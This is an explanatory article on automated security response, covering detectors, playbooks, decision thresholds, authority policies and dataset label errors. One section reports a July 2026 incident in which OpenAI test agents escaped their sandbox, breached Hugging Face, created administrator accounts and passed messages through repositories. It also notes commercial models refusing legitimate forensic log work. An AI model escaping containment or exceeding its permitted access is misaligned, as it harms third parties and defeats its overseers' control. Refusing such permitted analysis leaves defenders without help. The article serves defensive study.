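# Automated security response: how it depends on robust models, good data and human oversight

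## What automated security response does and what it relies on

Automated security response is software that chooses and carries out defensive actions during a suspected attack on an organisation's computers. It may close an alert as harmless, cut a laptop off from the network, disable a user account or change a firewall rule. It supports a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems and respond to attacks. Huang, Robin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* that SOCs still rely heavily on human experts to analyse and respond to alerts. The software takes over parts of that work.

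### From a login to a locked account

Someone signs in to a company's email service at 03:12 with an accounts clerk's user name and password, from a country where she has never worked. It may be a thief with a stolen password or the clerk on holiday.

The email service records the login's account, time, network address and browser, and whether the person passed a second check such as a code on a phone. These records, along with metrics and traces from other systems, make up the organisation's telemetry. This step is almost entirely automated. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers and correlates records while other tools monitor individual computers and the network.

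A detector then reads the login record. It may be a written rule, such as one that matches any first login from a new country, or a trained model that compares this login with the clerk's earlier ones. If the rule matches or the model's score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert, a report that some activity may be an attack.

The next step is triage, in which a person or a program decides whether to close the alert, investigate it or act on it. In the SOC that Ndichu and colleagues describe, Tier 1 analysts do the triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and do forensic work. Software can do much of the Tier 1 work on the clerk's login. It can look up her travel bookings, check for login attempts on other accounts from the same address, search her mailbox for a new forwarding rule, and then rank the alert or close it.

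If the login still looks bad, the SOC could telephone the clerk, force a fresh login or disable her account. These options differ in how much they disrupt her work if the suspicion is wrong. Software can recommend an option or choose one itself. Disabling the account and ending its open sessions is containment, an action that stops an attack from spreading, and software can do it in seconds through the email service's administrative interface. Some products on sale do this without human approval. *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (SecurityInfoWatch, July 2026) reports that the security vendor Blackpoint Cyber has released an agent that contains high-confidence identity threats in Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. A launch announcement is not evidence of how often the agent locks out the wrong person.

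During recovery, software can reset the clerk's password, delete a forwarding rule the intruder left and restore access so that the clerk can return to work. A person usually has to confirm that the caller asking for the account back is the clerk, and to judge what the intruder read.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

The oldest way to automate the chain is the playbook, a fixed procedure written in advance. SOCs run playbooks on security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms, which connect separate tools so that one procedure can control them all. A playbook for the login might revoke the session and open a ticket whenever an alert of a given type and severity arrives. Huang and colleagues describe playbooks as procedural checklists that enforce low-level settings without representing the goal behind them. This makes a playbook easy to inspect, but it also means that the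 playbook will lock out a travelling director as well as a thief if both match the condition.

Trained detectors use a statistical condition instead of a written one. A supervised classifier learns from past events that analysts labelled malicious or harmless. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and scores departures from it. Another component, often a playbook, turns the resulting score or label into an action. SOCs use such models in production, and Ndichu and colleagues list several peer-reviewed field studies in which analysts took part. However, only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey has production or field evidence, and many of the others rely on public benchmarks or simulations.

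An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns a policy, which maps the estimated state of the network to the next action. Designers first describe the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action moves the network from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each step. The agent then plays through many simulated attacks and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. In one study that Huang and colleagues review, the agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run reward expected from each action in each state. At every step the agent chose an action, such as restoring a computer to a known good state, without knowing for certain which computers the attacker held. Agents of this kind remain mostly in research, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the amount of computation they need and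 a lack of trust. They also note that the experiments tend to reduce a response to a push-button action in a controlled test environment, while a real response is often a sequence of steps that depends on the tools available.

Language-model agents are the newest kind. A large language model reads the alert and related records as text, calls tools to fetch more evidence, and writes a conclusion or issues a command. It needs no fixed table of states, so it can handle a log format or a phrase in an email that nobody anticipated. By 2026 some organisations were using language models for live triage and investigation, as in the Hugging Face case below. There is much less evidence on letting them contain attacks without approval.

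Real systems combine these. In the clerk's case, a trained detector might score the login, a language model might gather the context, and a playbook might lock the account.

### Degrees of independence

Huang and colleagues distinguish three terms that product literature tends to blur. In their usage, an automated system follows fixed rules and needs a person to start it, an autonomic system adapts and manages itself under limited human oversight, and an autonomous system operates without human intervention. Their definition of "automated" is narrower than the everyday one because it excludes a playbook that an alert triggers without human action. The phrase "automated security response" covers all these degrees of automation. Much of what vendors sell as autonomous would count as autonomic under these definitions, since a customer's staff can normally configure it and switch it off.

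Automated response systems also differ in when a person can step in. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action beforehand. For example, the software proposes disabling the clerk's account and waits for an analyst to agree. With a human on the loop, the software disables the account at once, and an analyst who is watching can stop or reverse the action. Either arrangement is possible however the system reaches its decisions, so a simple playbook may run without approval and a sophisticated agent may need approval for every action.

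### Alert volume and the arithmetic of rare attacks

The volume of events and alerts is one reason to automate security response. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports that large companies' SIEM systems take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, and that hundreds to thousands of detection rules produce about as many alerts per shift. These figures are not controlled measurements. Their survey also cites a measurement at one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

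Three ratios describe how a detector copes with such odds. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real attacks. If *p* is the proportion of events that are attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose 10 of 100,000 alerts (0.01%) stem from real attacks, and a second model picks out the alerts worth acting on. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the model flags 9 real attacks and about 1,000 harmless alerts, a precision of roughly 0.9%. Software that locked an account on every flag would lock out more than a hundred innocent people for each intruder. To raise precision to about 47% at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%. Ndichu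 and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this base-rate problem and call it a primary driver of alert fatigue, the decline in analysts' attention under a stream of false alarms. The problem also limits automated response, because a false-positive rate that seems low can still be far too high for unsupervised containment.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Speed is the other reason, and the best-documented recent case is an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, an internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off production safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a software-package store that was one of the few services they could reach. Once on the internet,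 they inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material that would help them solve the test.

On 11 July an agent published a dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return their own local files, including credentials, when they processed it. Later that day agents used a second flaw in the same data-processing service to run their own commands. According to OpenAI, they went from executing code in a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Of these, 7,677 took place on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily count in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

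Thirteen hours was enough time for a person to intervene, if the right person had been looking at the right evidence. The harder problem was the number of weak signals. Most of the agents' actions failed, and skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's engineers, who describe having to correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems while the agents kept trying new paths.

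Accounts of the detection differ in emphasis. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that its anomaly-detection pipeline, in which a language model triages telemetry, had detected the attack by correlating signals. Eleven days later the company published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary of it, several layers of tooling had produced signals, but the alerts stayed at too low a severity and nobody put them together while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came late. Hugging Face's later change to its alerting also suggests this, since a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

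Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. The company closed the flaws in its data processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Language models then helped to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. This took hours, when the company would have expected it to take days. The first models it tried were commercial ones accessed through an online interface, and they refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights that they could run on their own machines. The case therefore supports automated triage and forensics more than automated containment, since Hugging Face says its staff did most of the containment.

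OpenAI's experience suggests that human judgement is not always a safe fallback. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents probing its internal network. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that responders traced the activity to the test and on-call staff decided the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrative control of Artifactory. Responders took it offline and revoked credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

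A further alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests. Early on 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used to pass messages. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigators had found and was told that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

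### Three things that have to hold

A response system can take the right action on the clerk's login only if its model is robust, its data are sound and its objective matches what its supervisors want. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when attackers adapt or conditions change. Suppose the thief knows that detectors look for foreign addresses and unfamiliar browsers, so he routes his connection through a home network in the clerk's town and copies her browser's settings. The log records the login accurately, and the company's instructions are to lock any account that an intruder has taken over. But the model scores the login as harmless, and the thief reads her mail until someone notices by other means.

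Sound data means that the records a model was trained on, and those it now processes, accurately reflect events. In this case the clerk really is at home, but the company's table matching network addresses to countries is out of date and places her new internet provider abroad. Even a well-built model will flag the login as suspicious, because it appears to come from another country at an unusual hour. The software then locks her out, as its supervisors specified for such cases.

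Alignment here means that the system's decisions match what its authorised supervisors want and that those supervisors can still correct them. Suppose the thief is real, the records are accurate and the model identifies him correctly, but the developers trained the system to minimise the time to containment and gave no weight to disruption. On the morning of payday, it disables both the clerk's account and the shared account used to pay the company's staff, when ending a single session would have removed the intruder. An analyst restores the payroll account, but the system disables it again because nothing in its objective makes it defer to her.

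An analyst who sees only a locked account cannot tell which fault caused the lock, and each fault needs a different fix. Retraining helps if the model was weak. If the address table was wrong, retraining on the same records builds the table's error into the model. If the objective was wrong, a more accurate model will still disable the payroll account, and with higher confidence.

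## Deciding which actions the machine may take without approval

An organisation can limit the damage from a weak model, bad data or a wrong objective, even before it knows which of these it has, by deciding in advance which actions the software may take without approval. It records these decisions in an authority policy, a set of fixed rules outside the model. The policy needs a separate rule for each action, because the same software may be fit to end a login session but not to switch off a database.

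### Listing and rating the actions

The team first lists every action the software could take with the permissions it holds, including those nobody expects it to take. The team then rates each action on reversibility (how quickly and completely staff can undo it), blast radius (how many systems and people it can affect) and harm from delay (the further damage a real attack would do while the action waits for approval).

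Published schemes use similar ratings. In the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a manager sets a level of autonomy for each kind of action, based on how much harm a mistake could do and whether someone can undo it. The five levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars, run from a person doing all the work to software acting alone, with an audit afterwards. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five criteria: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure. Verifiability is high when a separate check, such as a phone call to the accounts clerk, can confirm the model's judgement, and adversarial exposure is high when an attacker can influence the evidence.

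The harm from delay is the easiest rating to leave vague. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) would require an agent to justify each containment action by its effects on data security, availability and business continuity. The agent would then have to predict what would happen if nobody acted, for example that ransomware would spread to neighbouring machines.

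Reversing an action may not undo all its effects. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a response agent, lets the agent take reversible actions without approval, such as cutting a live session, but not irreversible ones, such as wiping data or destroying a credential. That rule is easy to enforce, but it is based only on whether the technical change can be undone. If the agent disables a payroll account on payday, staff can re-enable it in a minute, but any wages it failed to send will still arrive late.

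*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns reversibility and blast radius into a single number. It deals with software that repairs faults in online services, which faces the same choice between acting and asking. For an action *a* with blast radius *B*(*a*) and a reversibility *r*(*a*) between 0 and 1, the rollback confidence is

*RC*(*a*) = 1 − (*B*(*a*) / *B*max) × (1 − *r*(*a*)),

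where *B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration in that incident. The software acts alone if the result reaches a set threshold and otherwise asks a person. Using 30 recovery records labelled by hand, the study set *r* at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration and 0.10 for a restart. A restart with a twentieth of the largest blast radius then scores 0.955, while a configuration rollback that is itself the largest option scores 0.90. So a small action that is hard to undo can be safer than a large one that is easy to undo.

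If the software is considering only one action, *B*(*a*) equals *B*max and the score is simply *r*(*a*), however many people the action affects. This is a weakness in security work, so a SOC that borrows the formula should use one fixed *B*max for the whole organisation. It also has to add the harm caused by delay and the chance that the alert is false, which the formula leaves out.

A company's completed list might look like this. The entries are judgements, and a hospital or a power company would make different ones.

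| Action | Reversibility | Blast radius | Cost of delay | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert as harmless | Staff can reopen it, but only if someone notices the mistake | Small if correct; unlimited if the attack is real | Low | Software alone, only for alert types with a measured rate of missed attacks |
| Quarantine an email | Full | One message | High until someone opens it | Software alone |
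| End a login session | The user signs in again and may lose unsaved work | One person | High | Software alone |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Minutes | One person | High if malware can spread | Software alone above a set probability of attack |
| Disable an ordinary account | Minutes, after an identity check | One person, in every application | High | Software alone above a higher probability |
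| Block an outside network address | Minutes | Everyone who shares the address | Medium | Software alone, for a limited time |
| Disable an administrator's or a service's account | Minutes, but dependent jobs may fail | Every system that uses the account | Very high | A person approves, paged at once |
| Wipe a machine | None without a backup | One machine | Low once the machine is isolated | A person approves |
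| Shut down a production database | Staff can restart it, but lost transactions may be gone | Most of the business | Varies; high during data theft | A named manager approves |

The rows marked "software alone" put an analyst on the loop, and the others put a person in the loop. VentureBeat's *Tier-1 SOC work is becoming code* advises teams to start where they can recover from a failure, and suggests phishing triage, password resets and matching against known malicious addresses or files. It recommends phishing triage because a secondary review can catch missed escalations, so that recommendation holds only if the organisation runs such a review.

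### When acting at once is better than waiting

Two rows of the table depend on a probability of attack, and a short calculation gives the threshold. Suppose an alert has probability *q* of being a real attack. Let *W* be the loss from acting on a harmless alert, and *D* the additional loss from a real attack while the alert waits for review.

Acting at once costs *W* if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*W*. Waiting costs *D* if the attack is real, so its expected cost is *qD*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *q*)*W* < *qD*, which rearranges to

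*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The same rule is easier to use as a ratio. The software should act when the number of real attacks per false alarm exceeds *W*/*D*. If a wrongful isolation does a tenth as much harm as delay, the break-even point is one real attack for every ten false alarms.

The rule assumes that the reviewer eventually reaches the right answer and, for a real attack, would order the same action, so the action's disruption is the same either way. The rule also leaves out the cost of the review. If acting at once saved a review costing *c*, the threshold would fall to (*W* − *c*)/(*W* + *D*). But an analyst should still check the action afterwards, so the saving is often small.

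Closing an alert needs a different rule, because its only benefit is saving the cost of a review. If a missed attack costs *M*, closing is worthwhile only when the probability of attack, *q*, times *M* is less than the review cost, *c*, or *q* < *c*/*M*. If a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $50,000, the probability of attack must be below 0.04%, or one in 2,500, so a verdict of "probably harmless" is far from enough to justify closing the alert.

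### A worked example

A hypothetical company's systems record 200,000 events a day, of which 20 are malicious. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so each day it flags 18 of the malicious events and about 200 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 8.3%.

Suppose every flag concerns a laptop. Wrongly isolating one costs $500 in lost work and support time, and leaving an infected one connected until an analyst is free costs $5,000. The threshold is therefore 500/5,500, or 9.1%, and the detector falls just short of it. For a production database, a wrongful shutdown costs $200,000 and a delay costs $50,000, so the threshold is 80%.

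The company now tries a stricter setting, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Precision rises to 13.8%, so laptops qualify for automatic isolation. If drift (a change over time in normal activity or in attacks) triples the false-positive rate, precision falls to 5.1% and laptops no longer qualify. The same happens if attackers learn to evade the detector and halve its recall, which lowers precision to 7.4%.

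| Setting | Real attacks flagged | Harmless events flagged | Precision | Daily gain from isolating at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 200 | 8.3% | −$10,000 |
| Stricter | 16 | 100 | 13.8% | +$30,000 |
| Stricter, after drift | 16 | 300 | 5.1% | −$70,000 |
| Stricter, after evasion | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | −$10,000 |

The gain in each row compares acting on the flags with sending them to review. It leaves out attacks that the detector never flags, and the stricter setting misses two more attacks a day than the looser one. The company can avoid that loss by running both settings at once. Software isolates the laptops that the stricter setting flags, and an analyst reviews the events that only the looser setting flags.

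For the database, the detector never comes close to 80% precision. At 80% recall, reaching that precision would require no more than four false alarms a day. That is a false-positive rate of about one in 50,000, roughly 25 times lower than the rate at the stricter setting.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits what an intrusion detector can do. He imagined a small site that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of around one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of those records at that false-alarm rate, about 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at a false-alarm rate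 of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if it caught every intrusive record.

In the ratio form of the rule, halving recall does the same harm as doubling the false-positive rate. But recall cannot exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches 80% of attacks can gain little from better recall, while its false-positive rate can improve or worsen a hundredfold. Axelsson assumed plausible figures and called for measurements to replace them, but the arithmetic holds for any site where attacks are rare.

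A low base rate does not justify ignoring the detector's signals either. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that this makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between ignoring the signals and acting on every one.

### A probability for each alert

The threshold applies to the probability that a particular alert is real, which can differ greatly from precision, an average over many alerts. In the worked example, if the looser setting flags everything that the stricter one does, its extra flags are 2 real attacks and 100 harmless events. Each extra flag therefore has about a 2% chance of being a real attack, although the looser setting's overall precision is 8.3%.

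A rule for acting without approval needs calibrated probabilities. A score is calibrated if, among all the alerts that receive a score of 0.2, about 20% turn out to be real. Many detectors rank alerts sensibly, but their scores aren't calibrated. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 otherwise). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Two commercial language models judging alerts scored 0.25 and 0.18. Two methods of combining detector signals scored 0.24 and 0.10. Small models that Canale trained for the task output a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a rule based on their confidence would have treated all alerts alike.

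A team without calibrated scores can group its past alerts by score and type, have analysts label a sample from each group, and use the share that were real attacks to estimate the probability that a new alert is real. The sample needs to be large enough to settle the decision. In the example, one day at the stricter setting yields 116 flags, of which 16 (about 14%) are real. The 95% confidence interval is about 7.5% to 20%, which includes the laptop threshold of 9.1%. A week of similar days narrows it to roughly 11% to 16%, entirely above the threshold, so the decision is clear if the analysts' labels are correct and conditions have not changed.

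### A simulated comparison of people and software

Canale also simulated the response itself. The study is a single-author preprint dated November 2026. It uses an imaginary company, modelled on what Google has published about its own infrastructure, with 200 people, 343 managed devices and about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. Canale injected 26 types of attack into this activity, along with harmless look-alikes such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Detectors turned events into signals, a second stage combined signals about the same or linked people and machines into alerts, and a language model assessed the alerts.

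The response test used a two-day run with 73 attack cases, of which the detection stages had caught 39. Canale compared three policies. In the first, a human reviewer checked every alert after a delay drawn from a working-hours distribution. In the second, software isolated the person or machine at once if the model classified the alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts classified as benign and sent the rest to a reviewer. The third policy raised the confidence needed for isolation to 0.95.

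Human review contained 32 cases in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes and required only 6 reviews a day, but it contained 17 cases. It took 16 actions a day, of which 2 were wrongful. The stricter policy took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful.

Faster containment did not make up for the missed attacks. Canale attributes the losses to attacks that the model closed, so closing alerts was the most damaging automatic action, even though it looks the least drastic in an action table. A company could avoid much of this harm by letting software isolate machines while a person still reviewed every alert the model marked for closing. It would keep the faster containment but lose most of the saving in reviews. The gap of about 20 minutes between the two medians may also partly reflect which attacks were easy for the model, since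 each median covers only the attacks contained under its policy.

The automatic policy's precision depends on how common attacks are. In the simulation, it took two wrongful actions a day. If the other 14 daily actions were correct, its precision was 87.5%, above even the 80% threshold for the database. But the simulated company faced about 49 attack cases a day, which Canale acknowledges is far more than a real organisation would see. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the look-alikes still caused two wrongful actions a day, precision would be about 6.5%, too low even for laptops. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of high-confidence cases with a small blast radius, with fixed rules limiting the model.

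### Limits on each action

The rule applies to one alert at a time and treats *W* as fixed. Limits in the authority policy can reduce *W* and also protect against errors that affect many systems at once.

An expiry time ends an action automatically unless an analyst extends it. If most of the $500 cost of isolating a laptop comes from lost working hours, releasing the laptop after one hour instead of four could reduce *W* to about $125 and the threshold from 9.1% to 2.4%. However, if nobody has checked the laptop by then, the software may release it while an intruder still controls it. An expiry time therefore needs a reminder that reaches a person before the action ends, and the policy may require a person to release any machine that shows strong evidence of infection.

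A rate cap limits how many actions the software may take in an hour or a day. The invented company would isolate about five laptops an hour at its stricter setting. With a cap of 15 an hour, a faulty update that made a thousand laptops look infected would disconnect 15 before the software had to stop and call someone. The total harm in such an event also depends on which laptops are isolated, because isolating a whole payroll team does more harm than isolating the same number of people scattered across the company. The software should send alerts beyond the cap to a person. If it dropped them, an attacker could use up the allowance with decoys and then begin the real attack.

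Some systems and accounts should be exempt from automatic action. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) uses fixed rules for this, since people can inspect and test them more easily than a model's probabilistic decisions. The rules can forbid action against addresses on an approved list and require approval before containment of a medium-risk event. A company's protected list would normally include its login servers, the accounts that staff need for recovery, and the domain name system (DNS) servers that translate names into network addresses. Because an intruder who takes over a protected machine won't be contained automatically, alerts about these machines should reach a person fastest.

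*SENTINEL-RL* adds a check that does not depend on someone writing the right list. The agent first runs each containment action in a copy of the network and looks for knock-on failures, such as those caused by quarantining the only working DNS server. This can catch dependencies that nobody remembered, as long as the copy is up to date.

The same design requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes and attach it to the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Staff should test the script on a real machine and check that isolating the machine does not also block the connection the reversal needs. They should also check that the original action worked. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* recommends recording the technical result separately from the decision, because a firewall error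 can make an approved block fail. Without that record, an analyst may believe that a machine is isolated when it is still connected.

### Attackers who provoke the defence

Automatic response gives an attacker a new way to cause harm. Many systems lock an account after several failed logins, so anyone who knows a colleague's user name can lock that colleague out without guessing the password. In the same way, an outsider who can easily produce activity that looks hostile and seems to involve a legitimate user, supplier or customer can cause an automated defence to block them.

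This undermines the threshold calculation in two ways. The company measured its precision on ordinary mistakes, so that figure is a poor guide to alerts that someone has manufactured. The attacker can also choose the victim and the moment, so *W* is no longer an average. Locking out the whole accounts department on payday costs much more than the $500 it may cost to lock out the accounts clerk on a quiet afternoon.

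The best protection is to tie each action to evidence that is hard to fake. Failed logins from outside should lead to a slower login page or a request for a second factor, both of which the real owner can get past. Disabling the account should require signs that an intruder has got in, such as a new forwarding rule in the mailbox. Rate caps and protected lists limit the damage when this fails. A sudden rise in automatic actions against one department or supplier should trigger an alert.

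### Wide autonomy or approval by default

Curt Aubley, chief executive of the security vendor Sevii, argues for wide autonomy. In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), he calls for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and remove threats at machine speed. Help Net Security's *Sevii unveils Cyber Swarm Defense Mode to stop AI-driven attacks at scale* (2026) reports his argument that attackers now operate at almost no cost and at any scale, and that a limited number of people cannot keep up. Many of Sevii's customers aim to stop a threat within 15 minutes of detection, and the product adds agents when the number of attacks puts a customer's response-time target at risk. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, though Canale's simulated reviewers did take a median of more than 15 minutes.

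In SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Steve Durbin argues that automated actions should require human approval by default. Durbin heads the Information Security Forum, an association that develops security practice for its member companies. He is mainly concerned that an autonomous system uses its own output as input for the next decision, so an early error can affect all later decisions. Few organisations can vouch for all their data, and models drift. He accepts that automated containment can help in the first few seconds of an attack, but he wants the software to hand over to a person as soon as its confidence drops or the stakes rise.

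Aubley's argument is about *D*, the rule's cost of delay. When attacks arrive faster than people can review them, each alert waits longer and *D* rises. If a long queue raised *D* for the laptop from $5,000 to $20,000, the threshold would fall from 9.1% to 2.4%, and even the original setting would justify automatic isolation. For the database, at a precision of 13.8%, *D* would have to exceed $1.25 million to justify an automatic shutdown. A heavy workload is therefore a good reason to automate cheap actions but is rarely enough to justify automating expensive ones.

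Aubley's own example mostly passes. He told SecurityWeek how Sevii's software handles a compromised laptop whose user is logging in to unfamiliar systems. It first investigates to confirm that the detection is real, then isolates the laptop, disables the account, ends open sessions and forces a password reset. The investigation helps because it raises *q* before the software acts. But the actions have different costs and should not all depend on one verdict. If disabling the account across every business application raised the total cost of a mistake to $2,000, the threshold for the full set of actions would be 28.6%, compared with 9.1% for isolation alone.

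The investigation is also weaker evidence if the same kind of model both detects a threat and confirms it. Ghanem gives the mathematics for a case where one model writes flawed code and another checks it. The chance that a flaw escapes both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between their failures, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. By the same reasoning, if two agents are trained on similar data, one may confirm the other's false alarm. A telephone call or a fixed rule is a more independent check.

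Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects the idea that attacks have only now reached machine speed. Writing as MalwareTech (2026) in *Machine Speed is a lie*, he points out that self-spreading attacks go back to the Morris worm of 1988, and argues that the defences that stop the fastest ones do not need AI. He objects to AI in particular, so a fixed rule that isolates a laptop in seconds would be compatible with his view. Prevention can also lower *D*. If a company divides its network so that one infected laptop can reach very little, there is less reason to act before a person has looked.

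Durbin's position fits the rule well when the team does not know *q*, because the team then cannot show that an alert passes the threshold. But requiring approval for everything is expensive once the team has measured *q*. In the worked example, sending all the strict laptop flags to review costs $30,000 a day more than isolating at once. His exception for the first seconds of an attack avoids most of that extra cost, so he and Aubley could agree on the laptop. They would still disagree about who has to prove the case for each further action.

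They also disagree about repair. Sevii describes agents that restore affected machines as well as isolating them, while Durbin maintains that people rebuild systems after a breach. The rule supports Durbin's view in most cases. Once software has isolated the laptop, the intruder can do little more from it, so *D* for the next step is mainly the employee's wait for a working machine. Wiping the disk could destroy evidence or the only copy of someone's work. Because *D* is low and *W* is high, the software should wait for a person.

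## Checking the data the system learns from and reads

The hypothetical company let software isolate laptops because its detector's precision was 13.8%, above the threshold of 9.1%. A team measures precision by running the detector on recorded events and comparing its output with what really happened. If the records are wrong, the company may give the software this authority based on a precision the detector never had. Once in service, the detector also depends on live data, so a broken feed can lead to bad decisions even if the model passed every test.

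Deliberate corruption needs separate defences, but a few tests that take little effort can find many accidental faults. The labels should be checked first, because almost every later test relies on them.

The best-documented examples come from the public dataset CICIDS2017. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity made it by recording five days of traffic on a small test network, with simulated users and 14 types of scripted attack. The program CICFlowMeter divided the traffic into flows, each of which should hold one connection between two machines, and described every flow with about 80 numbers, such as its duration and average packet size. The traffic in a successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, came from a simulated network of hundreds of machines in Amazon's cloud. Researchers use both datasets to train and compare network intrusion detection systems (NIDS). *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS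 Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) found more than 3,000 citations of the two datasets.

### Labels

A label records whether an event was an attack. In a SOC, labels usually come from the verdicts analysts entered when they closed alerts, and a tired analyst may have closed a real attack as harmless. In a research dataset, labels often come from a rule. For example, CICIDS2017 labels a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker's machine and a victim's during the hours of the attack, regardless of its contents.

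*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) re-examines the raw traffic behind a dataset. Many of the attack flows contained no data from the attacker, because the connection had failed or the other side had refused it. The dataset listed 1,507 flows of password guessing against a website, of which 151 remained after the researchers repaired the flow records and moved the empty ones to a separate "attempted" category. The botnet class shrank from 1,956 flows to 738 because the controlling server had refused two out of three connections from the infected machines. The total of 447,362 attempted flows in the paper's table seems to be a mistake, since it is exactly the number that the harmless class lost in an earlier step, and the attack classes lost only about 9,100 flows to the new category.

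The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each version of the data. On the original version, it found only 45% of the botnet flows in the test set. It had learned to look for reset packets, which refuse or break off a connection, so it recognised failed connections better than working ones. On the corrected version, it found 99%, partly because empty flows no longer counted as attacks. Overall accuracy was 99% on every version, so that figure alone did not reveal the problem.

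Software trained on the original labels might wrongly isolate a laptop that keeps retrying a connection to a broken mail server, and fail to isolate one that is receiving commands from a botnet.

Even rare label errors can do harm. If the hypothetical company mislabels 0.1% of harmless events as attacks, it creates about 200 false attack labels a day alongside at most 20 true ones, so at most about 9% of the events labelled as attacks are real attacks.

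To test the labels, two analysts should independently relabel a sample without seeing the original label or the detector's score. Only one in 10,000 of the company's events is malicious, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain none. The company should instead sample separately from events labelled as attacks, ordinary harmless events, and harmless events that the detector scored highly.

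Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances*, observe that practitioners often assume labels are correct and rarely verify them. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend checking false positives by hand and, where verdicts change over time, waiting for them to settle. They also warn against removing doubtful cases from the test set, because the detector will still encounter such cases in use and a test without them overstates its performance.

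### Coverage

Correct labels help only with situations that the data cover. Suppose the company trained its login model on head-office staff who keep regular hours. When the company opens a warehouse with a night shift, the model may mistake the new staff's logins for intrusions, causing the software to lock them out.

Arp and colleagues call this sampling bias. They checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Sampling bias was the most common, affecting 90% of the papers at least partly. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls.

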